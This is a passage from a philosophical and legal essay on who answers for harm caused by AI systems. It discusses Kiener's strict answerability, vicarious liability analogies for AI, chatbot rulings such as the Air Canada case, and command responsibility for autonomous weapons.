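1. She caused the harm or contributed to causing it.
2. She already had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

The lorry driver meets both conditions, even if he did not breach any duty, because drivers have a duty to avoid hitting people and he hit someone. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" by analogy with strict liability. Unlike someone who is strictly liable, someone who is strictly answerable can escape blame by showing that she took care, but she still has to give the explanation. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws a parallel with the reverse burden of proof in law, which requires a defendant to establish her own defence.

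Kiener's argument for strict answerability starts from John Gardner's claim that reasons do not disappear when people fail to act on them. If you had a reason to take your children to the beach today but didn't go, you now have a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver can't undo the child's death, but he can face the parents, tell them what happened and assure them that he takes their loss seriously. Kiener presents strict answerability as the best explanation of why the driver ought to do this, and admits that the argument is not conclusive.

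An obvious objection is that the driver did everything his duty required, so he seems to have nothing to make up for. Kiener replies that what happened still differs from what the driver's precautions were meant to achieve. This reply works better if we distinguish the duty to drive carefully from the reason behind it, which is to avoid killing people. The driver fulfilled the duty, but the child still died, and on Gardner's view it is the reason that persists. The condition about causation matters because it separates the driver from a bystander, who also had reason to want the child to live but didn't cause the death.

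### Shoemaker's objection

David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. He thinks people are answerable for what reflects the quality of their judgement. Answering for an act means saying why one did it despite the reasons against it, which requires having had access to those reasons. The driver did not know that a child was about to run into the road. He can explain why he took that route, but he never weighed any reason not to hit her. If Shoemaker is right, strict answerability is a contradiction in terms.

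Kiener replies that an earlier chance to take precautions is enough. Before the accident, the driver could check his brakes and slow down in residential streets, and he knew that these precautions were meant to protect pedestrians. He therefore had access to the relevant reasons when they could still guide him, and he can tell the parents how he responded to those reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) extends strict answerability to people who deploy AI agents and grounds it in the same way.

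Shoemaker could respond that this makes the driver answerable for his precautions and not for the death. That seems a fair description of what the driver can justify. But the parents are entitled to ask about his brakes only because he killed their child, so in that sense he still owes them an answer for the death. The disagreement matters less in practice, because he has to account for his precautions either way. Kiener's reply also limits who is strictly answerable. If a company assigns an employee to watch an AI system but gives her no way to stop it or report a problem, she has no chance to take precautions, and the company should give the explanation.

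### Who may ask, and what counts as an answer

The right to demand an answer belongs above all to the people harmed and their families. An eyewitness to the lorry accident could describe it more accurately than the driver, but her description would not replace his, because the parents want to hear why he acted as he did. If everyone already knows he was careful, he can answer in a sentence or two, but Kiener thinks the parents are still entitled to hear it from him.

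The answer may contain a justification, an excuse or an apology. A justification explains why the act was right in the circumstances, as when a surgeon says she amputated a leg to save the patient's life. Someone who offers an excuse admits that something went wrong but denies being at fault. A nurse who gave the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the bottle has an excuse. Both are defences against blame, but the surgeon and the nurse still owe their patients an explanation.

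Someone who apologises accepts that the harm is hers to answer for, rather than defending herself, and expresses respect for the person who suffered it. People often hear an apology as an admission of fault, so someone who was not at fault has to be careful about what she apologises for. The nurse can honestly say she is sorry she gave the patient a drug that hurt him, but she shouldn't say she was careless, even if that would comfort him.

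### Too many people to ask

If strict answerability exists, many people can owe an answer for the same harm caused by AI. When an autonomous car kills someone, the engineers, testers, interface designers, safety consultants, executives and user may all have contributed, and all of them had some duty to guard against collisions. Kiener therefore thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility rather than the gap people usually worry about.

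To work out who is answerable for a crash, Kiener considers different ways people can combine to cause one. In one example, Carol's software speeds the car up when its sensors mistake a brief gap in the fog for a clear road, and Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. The car skids only because of the speed and the tyres together. Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole accident, as they would be if either one's contribution had been enough to cause it on its own. Kiener follows Michael Zimmerman in denying that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it. But if Dan's settings had crashed the car, and Carol had only designed a faulty backup that would otherwise have crashed it, she would not be answerable, because her backup didn't cause the crash.

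This creates a practical problem, because the victims can't question everybody, and Kiener thinks singling out a few people would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that they might first approach those who bear more responsibility, which depends on how much each person contributed. But he also accepts Sara Bernstein's point that measuring a contribution depends on what causation is. If causing something means transferring energy to it, Carol contributes more when her action is sufficient for the crash without Dan's. If it means making a difference to whether it happens, she contributes more when the crash would not have happened without her. Victims should not have to decide which account is right before they can question anyone.

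A better solution is to rely on volunteers. Someone who declares herself answerable permits the victims to come to her first, so they do her no injustice by doing so. This also improves Kiener's 2022 proposal, because the volunteer's declaration no longer has to create responsibility where there was none.

The injustice also seems smaller than Kiener suggests. Asking one of ten answerable people to speak first is not much of a burden, provided the other nine remain answerable. It differs from sending only one of ten equally guilty people to prison, which would be unfair. The victims could start with whoever dealt with them directly, since that person can usually say who else was involved, and then go to whoever holds the system's records.

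A more serious worry is that answerability spreads too widely. Kiener assumes that everyone who helps develop or use an AI system shares a general duty to guard against its risks, however small their contribution. That could include a contractor who labelled a few hundred of the millions of images used to train the car. She would have almost nothing to tell the victims, and a form of responsibility that applied to her as much as to the chief engineer would have little value. Kiener's earlier measures of proximity and relevance could help if he also used them to decide who is answerable, and not only whose declaration is most valuable.

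### The missed tumour

*Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a radiologist who thinks a patient's tumour may be malignant. An AI system, which has a better record than he does, reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He may have disagreed with the system several times before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies because of the delay. Without the system, the radiologist would have trusted his own judgement.

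A system can improve care overall and still make this sort of error. Lang and colleagues cite a Google program for reading mammograms, reported in 2020, which reduced missed cancers by 9.4% compared with American radiologists. In testing, it still missed a cancer that all six human readers found. If the hospital had tested its system properly and the radiologist had no sign that this was one of its mistakes, it is reasonable to think that he was not at fault.

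Lang and colleagues think opaque medical AI leaves four gaps, because clinicians and developers can no longer fully carry out duties they would normally have. They propose that the people involved voluntarily divide these duties among themselves.

| Gap | The duty | Who takes it on |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipatory | Foreseeing where the system will err and preventing the harm | Developers |
| Explanatory | Telling patients how the system reached its result | Clinicians and hospital |
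| Retrospective accountability | Making amends for harm that has happened | Clinicians and hospital |
| Corrective | Preventing the same error from happening again | Developers |

Lang and colleagues rely on Kiener's idea that people can take on responsibility by declaration, but they want several parties to share it so that no one person bears the whole burden. They call this "responsibilization", a term they take from John Danaher, who used it for accepting responsibility for a tragic choice instead of passing it to someone else.

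Lang and colleagues describe the choice as "forced supererogation", Shlomo Cohen's phrase. An act is supererogatory if it goes beyond what duty requires. Declining to perform one is normally not wrong, but in Cohen's cases the only alternative is an act that is wrong though blameless. Lang and colleagues argue that refusing responsibility here would be wrong because hospitals and developers chose to use a system knowing that they could not see how it worked and that it would sometimes fail. They add that developers who refuse may become careless about the people their products affect, and clinicians may start to approve whatever the system recommends.

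Dividing the duties this way has a problem. Lang and colleagues identify the gaps using the principle that people can be obliged to do only what they can do. If nobody can explain why the system classified the tumour as benign, volunteering to explain it doesn't help. The hospital can take on only a substitute duty, such as telling patients about the system's opacity and error rate before they agree to rely on it. Developers may also be unable to find the cause of an error in an opaque system, but they can use the case to retrain it and test whether it does better on similar scans.

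On Kiener's later view, the radiologist is strictly answerable even if he doesn't volunteer, because he contributed to the death by not recommending a biopsy and guarding against missed cancers was part of his job. The developers are strictly answerable too. If the radiologist refuses to see the patient's widow, Lang and colleagues' view makes his refusal wrong but blameless, whereas on Kiener's view he has broken an obligation he could easily have kept. Kiener's view seems better here, because most people would blame the radiologist for refusing even if they thought his original decision was sensible.

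Lang and colleagues suggest that once the mistake is discovered, the doctor might tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry for having failed in his responsibility for the patient's health. That apology goes too far if he was not at fault, since it may suggest that he fell short of a standard he met. He could instead tell the widow that he suspected cancer, that the system disagreed, and that he gave its result more weight because it had been right before when he was wrong. He should admit that he cannot say why it was wrong this time. He can still apologise for his part in her husband's death and tell her what the hospital is doing about it.

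She might then ask why he didn't order the biopsy anyway. This is the hardest question for him, and the answer could show that he was at fault after all. Lang and colleagues doubt that hospitals should always settle such disagreements by consulting another doctor, who may share the first one's biases, but that concern doesn't apply to a biopsy. If the biopsy was safe and he still had serious doubts, deferring to the system may not have been reasonable, even though it was usually right. To justify his decision, he would have to compare the risks of the biopsy with the chance that the system was mistaken.

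Hospitals may worry that an apology will lead to a lawsuit, and may prefer their doctors to express sympathy without accepting responsibility. Lang and colleagues reply that clinicians should face less liability overall if the system reduces errors. That may reassure a hospital, but it is little comfort to a radiologist whose apology is read out in court by a lawyer. If the hospital wants him to answer honestly, it should agree to cover the legal costs.

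### Whether an answer is enough

The widow may feel that an explanation and an apology are too little for a death. In 2016 Danaher argued that robots will create a "retribution gap". When an agent causes serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. As machines do more, they will cause more of the harm, and often neither they nor the people behind them will deserve punishment. Danaher worried that the public would find scapegoats, or lose trust in a legal system that gave them nobody to punish.

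Kiener replies that a gap exists only if some kind of responsibility is both missing and needed. If people reliably answer for the harm they help to cause, he doesn't see what blame would add, and he challenges those who believe in a gap to explain it. In his view, the widow can still blame the radiologist if his answer reveals that he ignored a warning about the system, but she should not begin by assuming that somebody must be to blame.

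Kiener is right that the widow has no claim to see an innocent man punished, however strongly she wants it. But Danaher's argument is partly a prediction about how people will react, and Kiener does not show that answers will satisfy them. Meeting the widow could make things worse for the radiologist by giving her anger a target. Strict answerability could then become another way of putting the nearest employee in a moral crumple zone. The hospital can reduce this risk by sending someone senior with him and having the developer answer for the system.

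A company could also send a trained representative to apologise after every accident and change nothing. Blame and the threat of punishment might make that harder. Kiener says that what an answerable person owes may include precautions against future harm, but the victims need some way to check that the precautions have been taken. They also need to check the explanation, which usually requires access to records and an investigator who doesn't work for the company. An answer doesn't pay for a funeral or replace a lost income, so compensation has to come from insurance or legal liability. If the widow receives all of this and the investigation finds that nobody was at fault, she lacks only someone to blame.

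## Responsibility for what another has done

The law has long let victims collect compensation without showing that the party who pays did anything wrong. If a nurse carelessly gives a patient the wrong drug, the hospital that employs her has to pay, even if it chose her well and trained her properly. This is called vicarious responsibility. *Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2022) defines it as moral or legal responsibility for another party's actions, and distinguishes the contributing party, whose conduct led to the harm, from the liable party, who has to bear the consequences.

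A manager who helps the nurse falsify the patient's chart is complicit because she knowingly takes part in a wrong, while one who never checked the nurse's licence is negligent and answers for her own carelessness. The hospital may be liable even if it did neither. Glavaničová and Pascucci follow the legal theorist Peter Cane in calling this liability regardless of fault, since an employer can also be at fault. If an employee carelessly hurts someone with a tool the employer failed to maintain, the employer may be liable for both the employee's carelessness and its own. Vicarious liability also differs from accepting responsibility in advance. The hospital became liable by employing the nurse, whether or not it agreed to answer for her, and a notice at the entrance refusing responsibility would not normally change that.

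### How an employer becomes liable

In common-law countries, someone who sues an employer on this basis normally has to establish three things:

1. The person who caused the harm was an employee, not an independent contractor.
2. The employee committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence or assault.
3. She committed it in the course of her employment.

Courts interpret the last requirement broadly. In a 1942 British case, a driver delivering petrol threw away a lit match and caused an explosion, and his employer was liable even though his smoking did not benefit its business. In a Canadian case the same year, a company was liable when an employee crashed his own uninsured car on company business, even though it had expressly forbidden employees to use uninsured cars for work. More recent decisions, beginning with *Bazley v Curry* in Canada in 1999, extend the rule to abuse and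 harassment by staff. If courts applied the same approach to AI agents, a company could not escape liability by showing that it had forbidden what its agent did.

Several justifications exist for making the employer pay, but none works perfectly. One is that the employer controls the work. That fits a foreman who tells labourers how to dig, but an airline is liable for its pilots' mistakes even though its managers can't tell them how to land. Cane answers that an employer needs only legal authority over the employee. This answer is useful for AI because a deployer usually has the authority to restrict a system or switch it off, even when the deployer can't predict what the system will do.

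Cane also holds that people who employ others to further their own projects should bear the cost of the wrongs that the employment made possible. A related argument is that a business should pay for the risks it creates. The legal scholar Anthony Gray objects that this doesn't explain why a company is not liable for its independent contractors, and that it works badly for charities, since the children may end up on the street if the cost of abuse claims closes a children's home. The employer's ability to pay is an even weaker justification for liability, because it would apply equally to any rich bystander.

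Making employers pay for their staff's wrongs gives them a reason to prevent those wrongs, but Robert Stevens objects that deterrence cannot explain why an employer who took every care must also pay. A partial reply is that courts can't see every precaution, so a firm that pays for all its employees' wrongs has a reason to take even the precautions that no victim could prove it had neglected. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) adds that if companies had to pay for their staff's mistakes but could avoid paying for the same mistakes by blaming an AI system's autonomy, they would have one more reason to replace their staff with AI.

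Jason Neyers instead bases vicarious liability on the employment contract, which he thinks contains an implied promise by the employer to cover the employee for liability she incurs while doing the employer's business. The victim in effect takes over the employee's claim against the employer. This theory doesn't apply to AI systems, because they incur no liability that anyone could promise to cover. Glavaničová and Pascucci keep Neyers's idea that liability should trace back to a decision by the liable party, but they don't require an implied promise. In their view, vicarious responsibility is fair only if the liable party voluntarily entered into a relationship with the contributing party, for instance by hiring her, lending her a car or, if she is a child, taking on her care.

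A company that deploys an AI system easily meets this condition, while an employee whose manager tells her to use it may not. But meeting the condition is not enough to make someone responsible. Someone who hires a taxi does so voluntarily but is not liable if the driver hits a cyclist. The question of which relationship deploying an AI system resembles therefore remains open.

### Employee, child, animal or product

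Legal analysis normally begins with what kind of thing caused the harm. *Vicarious Liability for AI* (2023) points out that an algorithm is a trainable artefact with an off switch, not a person or a natural phenomenon such as a typhoon. The four usual analogies have different consequences for the victim.

| The AI system is like | Who pays | Whether the payer's fault matters | What the victim must show |
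|---|---|---|---|
| An employee | The deployer | Usually not | The system committed a wrong in the course of its work |
| A child | Whoever has authority over the system | Depends on the country | The system did the damage, and in some countries that the payer was careless |
| An animal | The owner or keeper | Often not | The system did the damage |
| A product | Mainly the manufacturer | Not under strict product liability | The system was defective and the defect caused the harm |

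The employee analogy is attractive because many companies use AI for work that their staff used to do. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that a company liable for inaccurate summaries by human writers should be liable for the same errors by an AI agent. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, American law would add the agent's whole share of responsibility to the deployer's. If a jury found an AI agent 70% responsible for an accident, the deployer would owe the victim that share of the damages. However, an employer can sometimes recover its loss from the careless employee, whereas a deployer could recover only from another company, such as the provider.

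The French Civil Code makes parents liable for harm caused by minor children who live with them and over whom they exercise parental authority, whereas common-law countries generally hold parents liable only for their own carelessness. The French rule depends on who has authority over the child now, not on who brought the child up. By analogy, a deployer that runs an AI system and can restrict it would be liable, even though the provider trained it. A provider that still controls the system through updates would also have present authority over it.

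Present AI systems are more like animals than children, because an animal acts on its own initiative but isn't a moral agent. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that dogs are legal objects even though they can injure people, and that liability for AI systems likewise falls on owners, manufacturers or users. Strict liability for straying cattle doesn't depend on showing that the animal was at fault. The analogy is weakest on the range of possible harm. A farmer knows roughly what damage cows can do to a neighbour's field, but the harm an AI system can do is harder to predict and can change overnight with a software update.

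Treating the system as a product shifts the cost from the deployer to the manufacturer. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The victim must prove a defect but not negligence, and legal systems differ on what that requires. Under the American test described in *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*, a product is defective only if the risk was foreseeable and a reasonable alternative design could have reduced it. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, which discusses British law, says that a victim need not show that the harm was foreseeable, and that a system that makes systematic errors is arguably defective.

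*Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) proposes classifying inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would help American victims because they would not normally have to show that a better design was available. But a product can cause harm while working properly. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025) gives the example of a drone that lands itself to avoid hitting a passenger aircraft, as its makers intended, and damages something on the ground.

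### Whether a machine can commit a wrong

The main difficulty with the employee analogy is the second step of an employer's liability, which requires the employee to have committed a tort. Suppose a carer with no history of illness has a seizure while lifting a patient and drops him. She wasn't negligent, so her employer is not vicariously liable. If an AI system dropped a patient, a court would have to decide whether its failure was more like carelessness or a seizure. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* reports that there is currently no way to determine whether a system "acted negligently", and that this could leave a patient with no remedy.

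*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) argues that an employer may lack the control over an autonomous system that vicarious liability requires, and calls the result an "enterprise responsibility gap". This seems a less serious obstacle than the lack of a wrong by the system itself, since employers already pay for the mistakes of pilots and surgeons whose work they cannot direct.

A court could ask whether the same act would have been negligent if a human had done it. This test works for a system that drives through a red light, but it works badly for the system that missed the tumour, because that system still had a better record than the radiologist. The court could instead compare the system with other AI systems, but it would then be asking whether the product was good enough.

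In *Vicarious liability* (2022), Glavaničová and Pascucci propose making the manufacturer of an AI system vicariously liable in law for harm, but only harm from design defects. A narrow version fits easily into existing law, while a wider one would cover more cases but requires legal reform and a broader notion of vicarious liability. Existing law can already hold a manufacturer liable when its engineer was negligent, because the engineer is an employee who committed a tort. If every engineer was careful, the law has to allow liability for a contribution to harm that involved no wrongdoing. Glavaničová and Pascucci's general account allows for this, since they say that an animal that breaks a hotel vase is responsible in the sense of having contributed to the damage, though it owes nothing.

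Dropping the requirement of a wrong solves the difficulty, but it makes the proposal look much like strict product liability. Calling the liability "vicarious" mainly adds a reason why the manufacturer should pay: it voluntarily built the system and put it into use. The proposal is also restricted to design defects, so it doesn't cover the drone that lands as its makers intended.

### The company's own act

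Some courts have avoided the difficulty by treating an AI system's output as the company's own statement. The clearest example is a decision by Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm about a chatbot on a medical practice's website. The chatbot allegedly misdescribed the doctors' area of practice, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). MME (2026) reports that the court treated the false answers as misleading commercial acts by the company and ordered it to stop. The court considered the chatbot part of the business, not a "third party", and held that correct programming and training data were no defence.

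A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about a discount. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* puts the award at 812.02 Canadian dollars. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that a Munich court has also attributed the content of Google's AI search summaries directly to Google. That ruling was not final, and Google said it would appeal.

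The companies in these cases answered for their own statements, so strictly speaking the cases do not involve vicarious liability. This makes them easier for victims, because a court that asks only whether a company's website misled customers need not decide whether a chatbot can be careless. The approach helps victims less when the law requires negligence, since treating a robot's movement as the company's own act doesn't show that the company was careless. The decisions also concern what chatbots said, and it is uncertain how far courts will extend them to agents that make purchases or operate equipment.

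California has taken the more limited step of barring defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, took effect on 1 January 2026 and still allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers and users are liable if their oversight or deployment falls below a reasonable standard of care. The statute therefore removes a defence but does not attribute the system's act to the defendant.

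### Moral entanglement

Even a perfect liability rule would not settle what the people who built a system ought to do when it hurts someone. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, objects that strict liability doesn't settle whether to blame the people who pay or how else to respond to them. Goetze accepts that often nobody is to blame for harm caused by autonomous systems, but argues that the professionals who designed the systems have an obligation to take responsibility for it.

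Goetze gives the example of a child who angrily pours hot gravy into his cousin's lap at dinner. His parents did not do it, but people expect them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they merely scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves. Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement". The parents' past choices have shaped how the child behaves, so it is unclear where their agency ends and his begins. This gives them reasons to take on some of the duties a wrongdoer would have. These reasons are stronger when the connection is more central to a person's identity, and in the strongest cases they become obligations.

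Designers are entangled with their systems in a similar way. They choose the training data and the reward function, which scores the system's behaviour during training, and they decide when training is finished. Even when the system behaves in a way nobody chose, its responses reflect their intentions. Goetze adds that designers are well placed to anticipate harm and correct it. When a system injures someone, they should apologise, help explain what happened, offer compensation if possible and change the system. Military personnel and politicians who authorise a weapon are entangled with it too. Kiener's strict answerability has similar results for people who helped cause the harm, but Goetze's account also covers an employee who apologises for her company's pollution even though she had no direct part in it.

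The gravy case is convincing, but it isn't clear that uncertainty about the limits of one's agency explains it. If an investigation showed exactly which of the parents' choices had influenced the child, they would still owe the cousin an apology. The appeal to identity also has the awkward consequence that an engineer who lives for her work would owe the victims more than a colleague who did the same job only for the salary. Goetze could reply that the professional role matters, not how much someone cares about it, but then the duties of the role seem to explain most of what the engineer owes.

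### Delegation

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, starts from the decision to delegate a task to a machine. She calls the system a proxy and the people who delegate to it principals. Her use of "principal" is broader than the one that refers only to the person who sets an AI agent's task. Low-level principals, such as a manager who puts a robot to work, delegate tasks where the system is used. High-level principals design the system, set its limits and approve it for that purpose.

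Porter uses T. M. Scanlon's distinction between two parts of responsibility, attributability and blameworthiness. A harm is attributable to someone if it can be a basis for judging her morally, and she is blameworthy if that judgement should be negative. Porter argues that harm done by an autonomous system is attributable to the principals at both levels, even if they had lost control of the system and could not have known what it would do. On this view, delegation is an exception to the usual conditions of control and knowledge.

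The principals are to blame as well if they were negligent in deciding to delegate. They can also be blameworthy if they considered only the likelihood and severity of harm, left moral values out of their assessment, and exposed people to the risk for a purpose that did not justify it. Porter calls this standard strict, but it is much less strict than the blank check, because principals escape blame if they assessed the risk properly and had a good enough reason to take it.

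Her account explains why commanders have something to answer for when weapons they deployed kill prisoners. But her exception to the control and knowledge conditions needs a strong defence. One reason to accept it is that the principals still controlled the decision to delegate, though it is hard to say who made that decision. A care worker whose employer requires her to use a robot switches it on, but she hasn't really delegated anything.

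### The lifting robot

Porter describes a care home whose manager, David, has introduced robots that help residents stand up. The robots were developed with help from gerontologists and physical therapists, and adapt to each person. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching Tom's shoulders and wrists. Suppose that no reasonable test would have revealed the problem.

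Under Glavaničová and Pascucci's proposal, Tom's claim depends on whether the robot had a design defect. On the American test it probably did not, because nobody could have foreseen the risk. He has a better chance in Europe, since a robot that injures the people it lifts is not as safe as they are entitled to expect. But European product law generally allows a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, so the manufacturer may escape liability here. If Tom sues the care home as the robot's employer, he has to show that the robot committed a wrong. A human carer who pulled that hard because a lawnmower distracted her would be negligent, but the robot has no attention, so it could not have been distracted as she was.

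Goetze thinks that even though the harm was unforeseeable, the designers should apologise to Tom, try to find out what went wrong and change the robot, and David should apologise too because he chose to use the robot. This seems right, although they may never be able to tell Tom why it happened. Goetze says they might also owe compensation, but a salaried engineer can hardly pay for months of physiotherapy.

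On Porter's account, the injury is attributable to David and to the people who designed and approved the robot. It is not attributable to the gardener, even though his lawnmower helped cause it, because he delegated nothing. David and the designers are probably not blameworthy, since they were careful and the robots help residents and spare staff exhausting work. Their decision was good but turned out badly for Tom, who would be wrong to resent them for it.

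A resident injured by a care home's robot needs someone to pay for his treatment. A legislature could make the home liable whenever its robots injure a resident, as a farmer is for his cattle. The home could then recover what it can from the manufacturer. The home chose the robots, benefits from them and can insure against accidents. But a small home that could not afford the premium might go back to lifting residents by hand.

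## Responsibility for failing to supervise

In Porter's care home, the law could make the home pay for Tom's injuries even if its manager, David, had done everything well. But suppose two other residents had complained that week about the robot pulling too hard, and David had filed their complaints without reading them. He would then be personally responsible for a supervisory fault, which is a failure to prevent, detect or correct something he had a duty to supervise.

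Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for what its employee did, even if the employer was careful. A supervisor is responsible for what she herself did or failed to do, so she has a defence if she took reasonable care. Supervisory fault also avoids Kiener's objection to the blank check. David is a fitting target of blame because he ignored the complaints, whether or not he ever signed anything. It is hard to say how much a supervisor has to do, since almost any disaster looks preventable afterwards. Courts that try military commanders for the crimes of their troops have given the most detailed answer.

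### Command responsibility

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japan's army in the Philippines in October 1944, less than two weeks before American forces landed. Over the following months his troops murdered and raped civilians on a huge scale, especially in Manila. American prosecutors charged him with failing to control his men and so permitting them to commit atrocities, not with ordering the crimes. A US military commission sentenced him to death, and in *In re Yamashita* (1946) the Supreme Court refused to intervene. The majority held that the law of war requires a commander to take appropriate measures within his power to protect prisoners and civilians from his troops.

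Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and his control over his men, and were now condemning him for the resulting disorder. The charge also did not allege that Yamashita knew about the crimes. The majority did not review the evidence, so the case gives little guidance on how much a commander has to know or what he can reasonably do, and lawyers still disagree about whether it made Yamashita strictly liable.

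Later law is more precise. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes a military commander criminally responsible if five things are true:

1. Her forces committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime.
2. She had effective control over those forces.
3. She knew that they were committing such crimes or were about to, or should have known in the circumstances.
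4. She failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within her power to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities for investigation and prosecution.
5. The crimes were a result of her failure to control her forces properly.

Effective control means the practical ability to prevent crimes or punish them. Rank alone doesn't establish it, so a colonel whose militia ignores him lacks effective control. A warlord may have it without any official rank.

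The phrase "should have known" introduces a negligence standard. A commander who never asks why one of her units takes no prisoners can be responsible for the crimes she would have discovered by asking. The duty to act also continues after a crime, because a commander who learns of a massacre too late to stop it can still have the killers arrested. This makes the fifth element, causation, awkward, since her failure to punish a massacre can't have caused it. It might encourage the next one, though, and judges have disagreed about how strong the causal link has to be.

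Article 28 is more lenient toward civilian superiors, such as ministers and company directors. A civilian is responsible only if she knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and the crimes must concern activities within her effective responsibility and control. The usual justification is that an army controls its soldiers at all times and has its own courts to punish them, whereas a civilian manager has authority over her staff only at work. If a general never opened the incident reports on an AI weapon, a court could find that she should have known what was in them. If the chief executive of a contractor that operated the same weapon said she didn't know, prosecutors would have to show that she had deliberately ignored clear information.

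### How much is reasonable

The ICC's most important decision on reasonable measures concerns Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician whose armed movement sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to defend that country's president. The troops murdered, raped and looted while Bemba stayed mostly in Congo. In 2016 the trial judges convicted him as a commander and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

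Bemba had set up an inquiry, a court-martial had tried several of his soldiers for looting, and he had written to the authorities in the Central African Republic about the allegations. The trial judges thought that these measures fell far short of what he could have done, and that he had taken them largely to protect his movement's reputation. The majority on appeal found serious errors in this reasoning. The trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulty of investigating troops in a foreign country, and had treated his motives as settling whether the measures were adequate. They had also judged his actions against a list, drawn up with hindsight, of what he might have done. The majority held that a commander does not have to take every conceivable measure, and may weigh the drawbacks and practicality of each. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

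The majority was right that a measure can be adequate even if the commander took it for selfish reasons, as when an inquiry meant to protect his reputation still finds the killers. But the decision also gives distant commanders a reason to argue that distance excuses them, and people who supervise AI systems are often far from those systems. Bemba had to work through other people in a country whose authorities he did not control, a difficulty that a commander does not face if her drones respond to a recall signal. If her duty depends on what she is able to do, she has a greater duty when she has a working off switch.

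### When the subordinate is a machine

Suppose that on Monday the patrol drone in Himmelreich's example kills surrendering soldiers by mistake. The commander receives a report but sends the drone out again unchanged on Tuesday, and it kills another group. This is clearly a failure to supervise, but Article 28 does not cover it, because none of her forces committed a crime. The ICC can try only human beings, and most crimes under its statute require intent and knowledge, which the drone lacks.

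Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made this objection in a 2015 report on the lack of accountability for "killer robots", and added that a commander cannot punish a robot. St Amant, Brewer and Fields (2018), in *Tracing Moral Agency in Robot Behavior*, a technical note for the US Army Research Laboratory, also doubt that people can hold a robot to account by punishing it. They conclude that people must trace responsibility for its behaviour to the humans who designed it, programmed it and set it in motion.

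If an operator deliberately sends the drone against civilians, command responsibility applies as usual, because the operator is a human subordinate who has committed a crime. The doctrine is harder to apply when no human has committed one. One proposal is to treat the weapon itself as a subordinate, and Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argued in 2020 that command responsibility could apply to autonomous cyber weapons in this way. Most elements of the doctrine carry over fairly well. Effective control becomes the ability to restrict, recall or switch off the weapon, and what the commander should have known depends on test results and incident reports.

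Even the duty to punish has a rough equivalent. St Amant and colleagues imagine investigators looking for a robot that has done something terrible. The robot they find says it is an exact copy of the one they want. With ordinary machines this makes no difference, because every copy has the same fault and engineers have to fix them all. A commander who learned of Monday's killings would therefore have to ground every drone that ran the same software, which is more than anyone would ask of her if a single soldier had murdered a prisoner.

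A drone's act does not meet the requirement of a crime. A court could ask whether the act would have been a crime if a human had done it, but a soldier who honestly mistook the prisoners for fighters would usually not be guilty of a war crime either. To find a crime, the court would have to imagine a soldier who knew that the men were surrendering, even though the drone had not identified them as surrendering. The Rome Statute also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, so states would probably have to amend it to allow this approach. The court would also be holding the commander responsible for a war crime that nobody committed.

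A better proposal is to make the failure to supervise an offence of its own. German law already comes close. A commander who intends her subordinates' crimes to go ahead, or knowingly lets them happen, is punishable as if she had committed them. One who merely fails to supervise properly is guilty of a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years if the failure was intentional and three if it was negligent. The German offence still requires a subordinate's crime, but a legislature could instead require that an autonomous weapon killed a protected person and that the commander could have foreseen and prevented the death. In the drone case, a court could then convict the commander for sending the drone out again on Tuesday.

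If the commander was only careless, the three-year sentence reflects how much she was to blame, though some victims' families will think it too little for a massacre. Their complaint is reasonable if she wanted the prisoners dead, but then she is guilty of murder and prosecutors don't need the lesser offence. If nothing had warned her about the fault, the proposal also leaves Monday's killings without a culprit, because an offence of failing to supervise doesn't cover somebody who supervised well, and convicting her would be unjust.

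### Charging the decision to deploy

Prosecutors could instead ignore supervision and charge the commander with launching the weapon recklessly or negligently. They would treat the drone as a dangerous object, like a mortar with a faulty sight, and the commander as the person who committed the crime. Many countries' manslaughter laws already allow this, and American military law also punishes negligent homicide and dereliction of duty.

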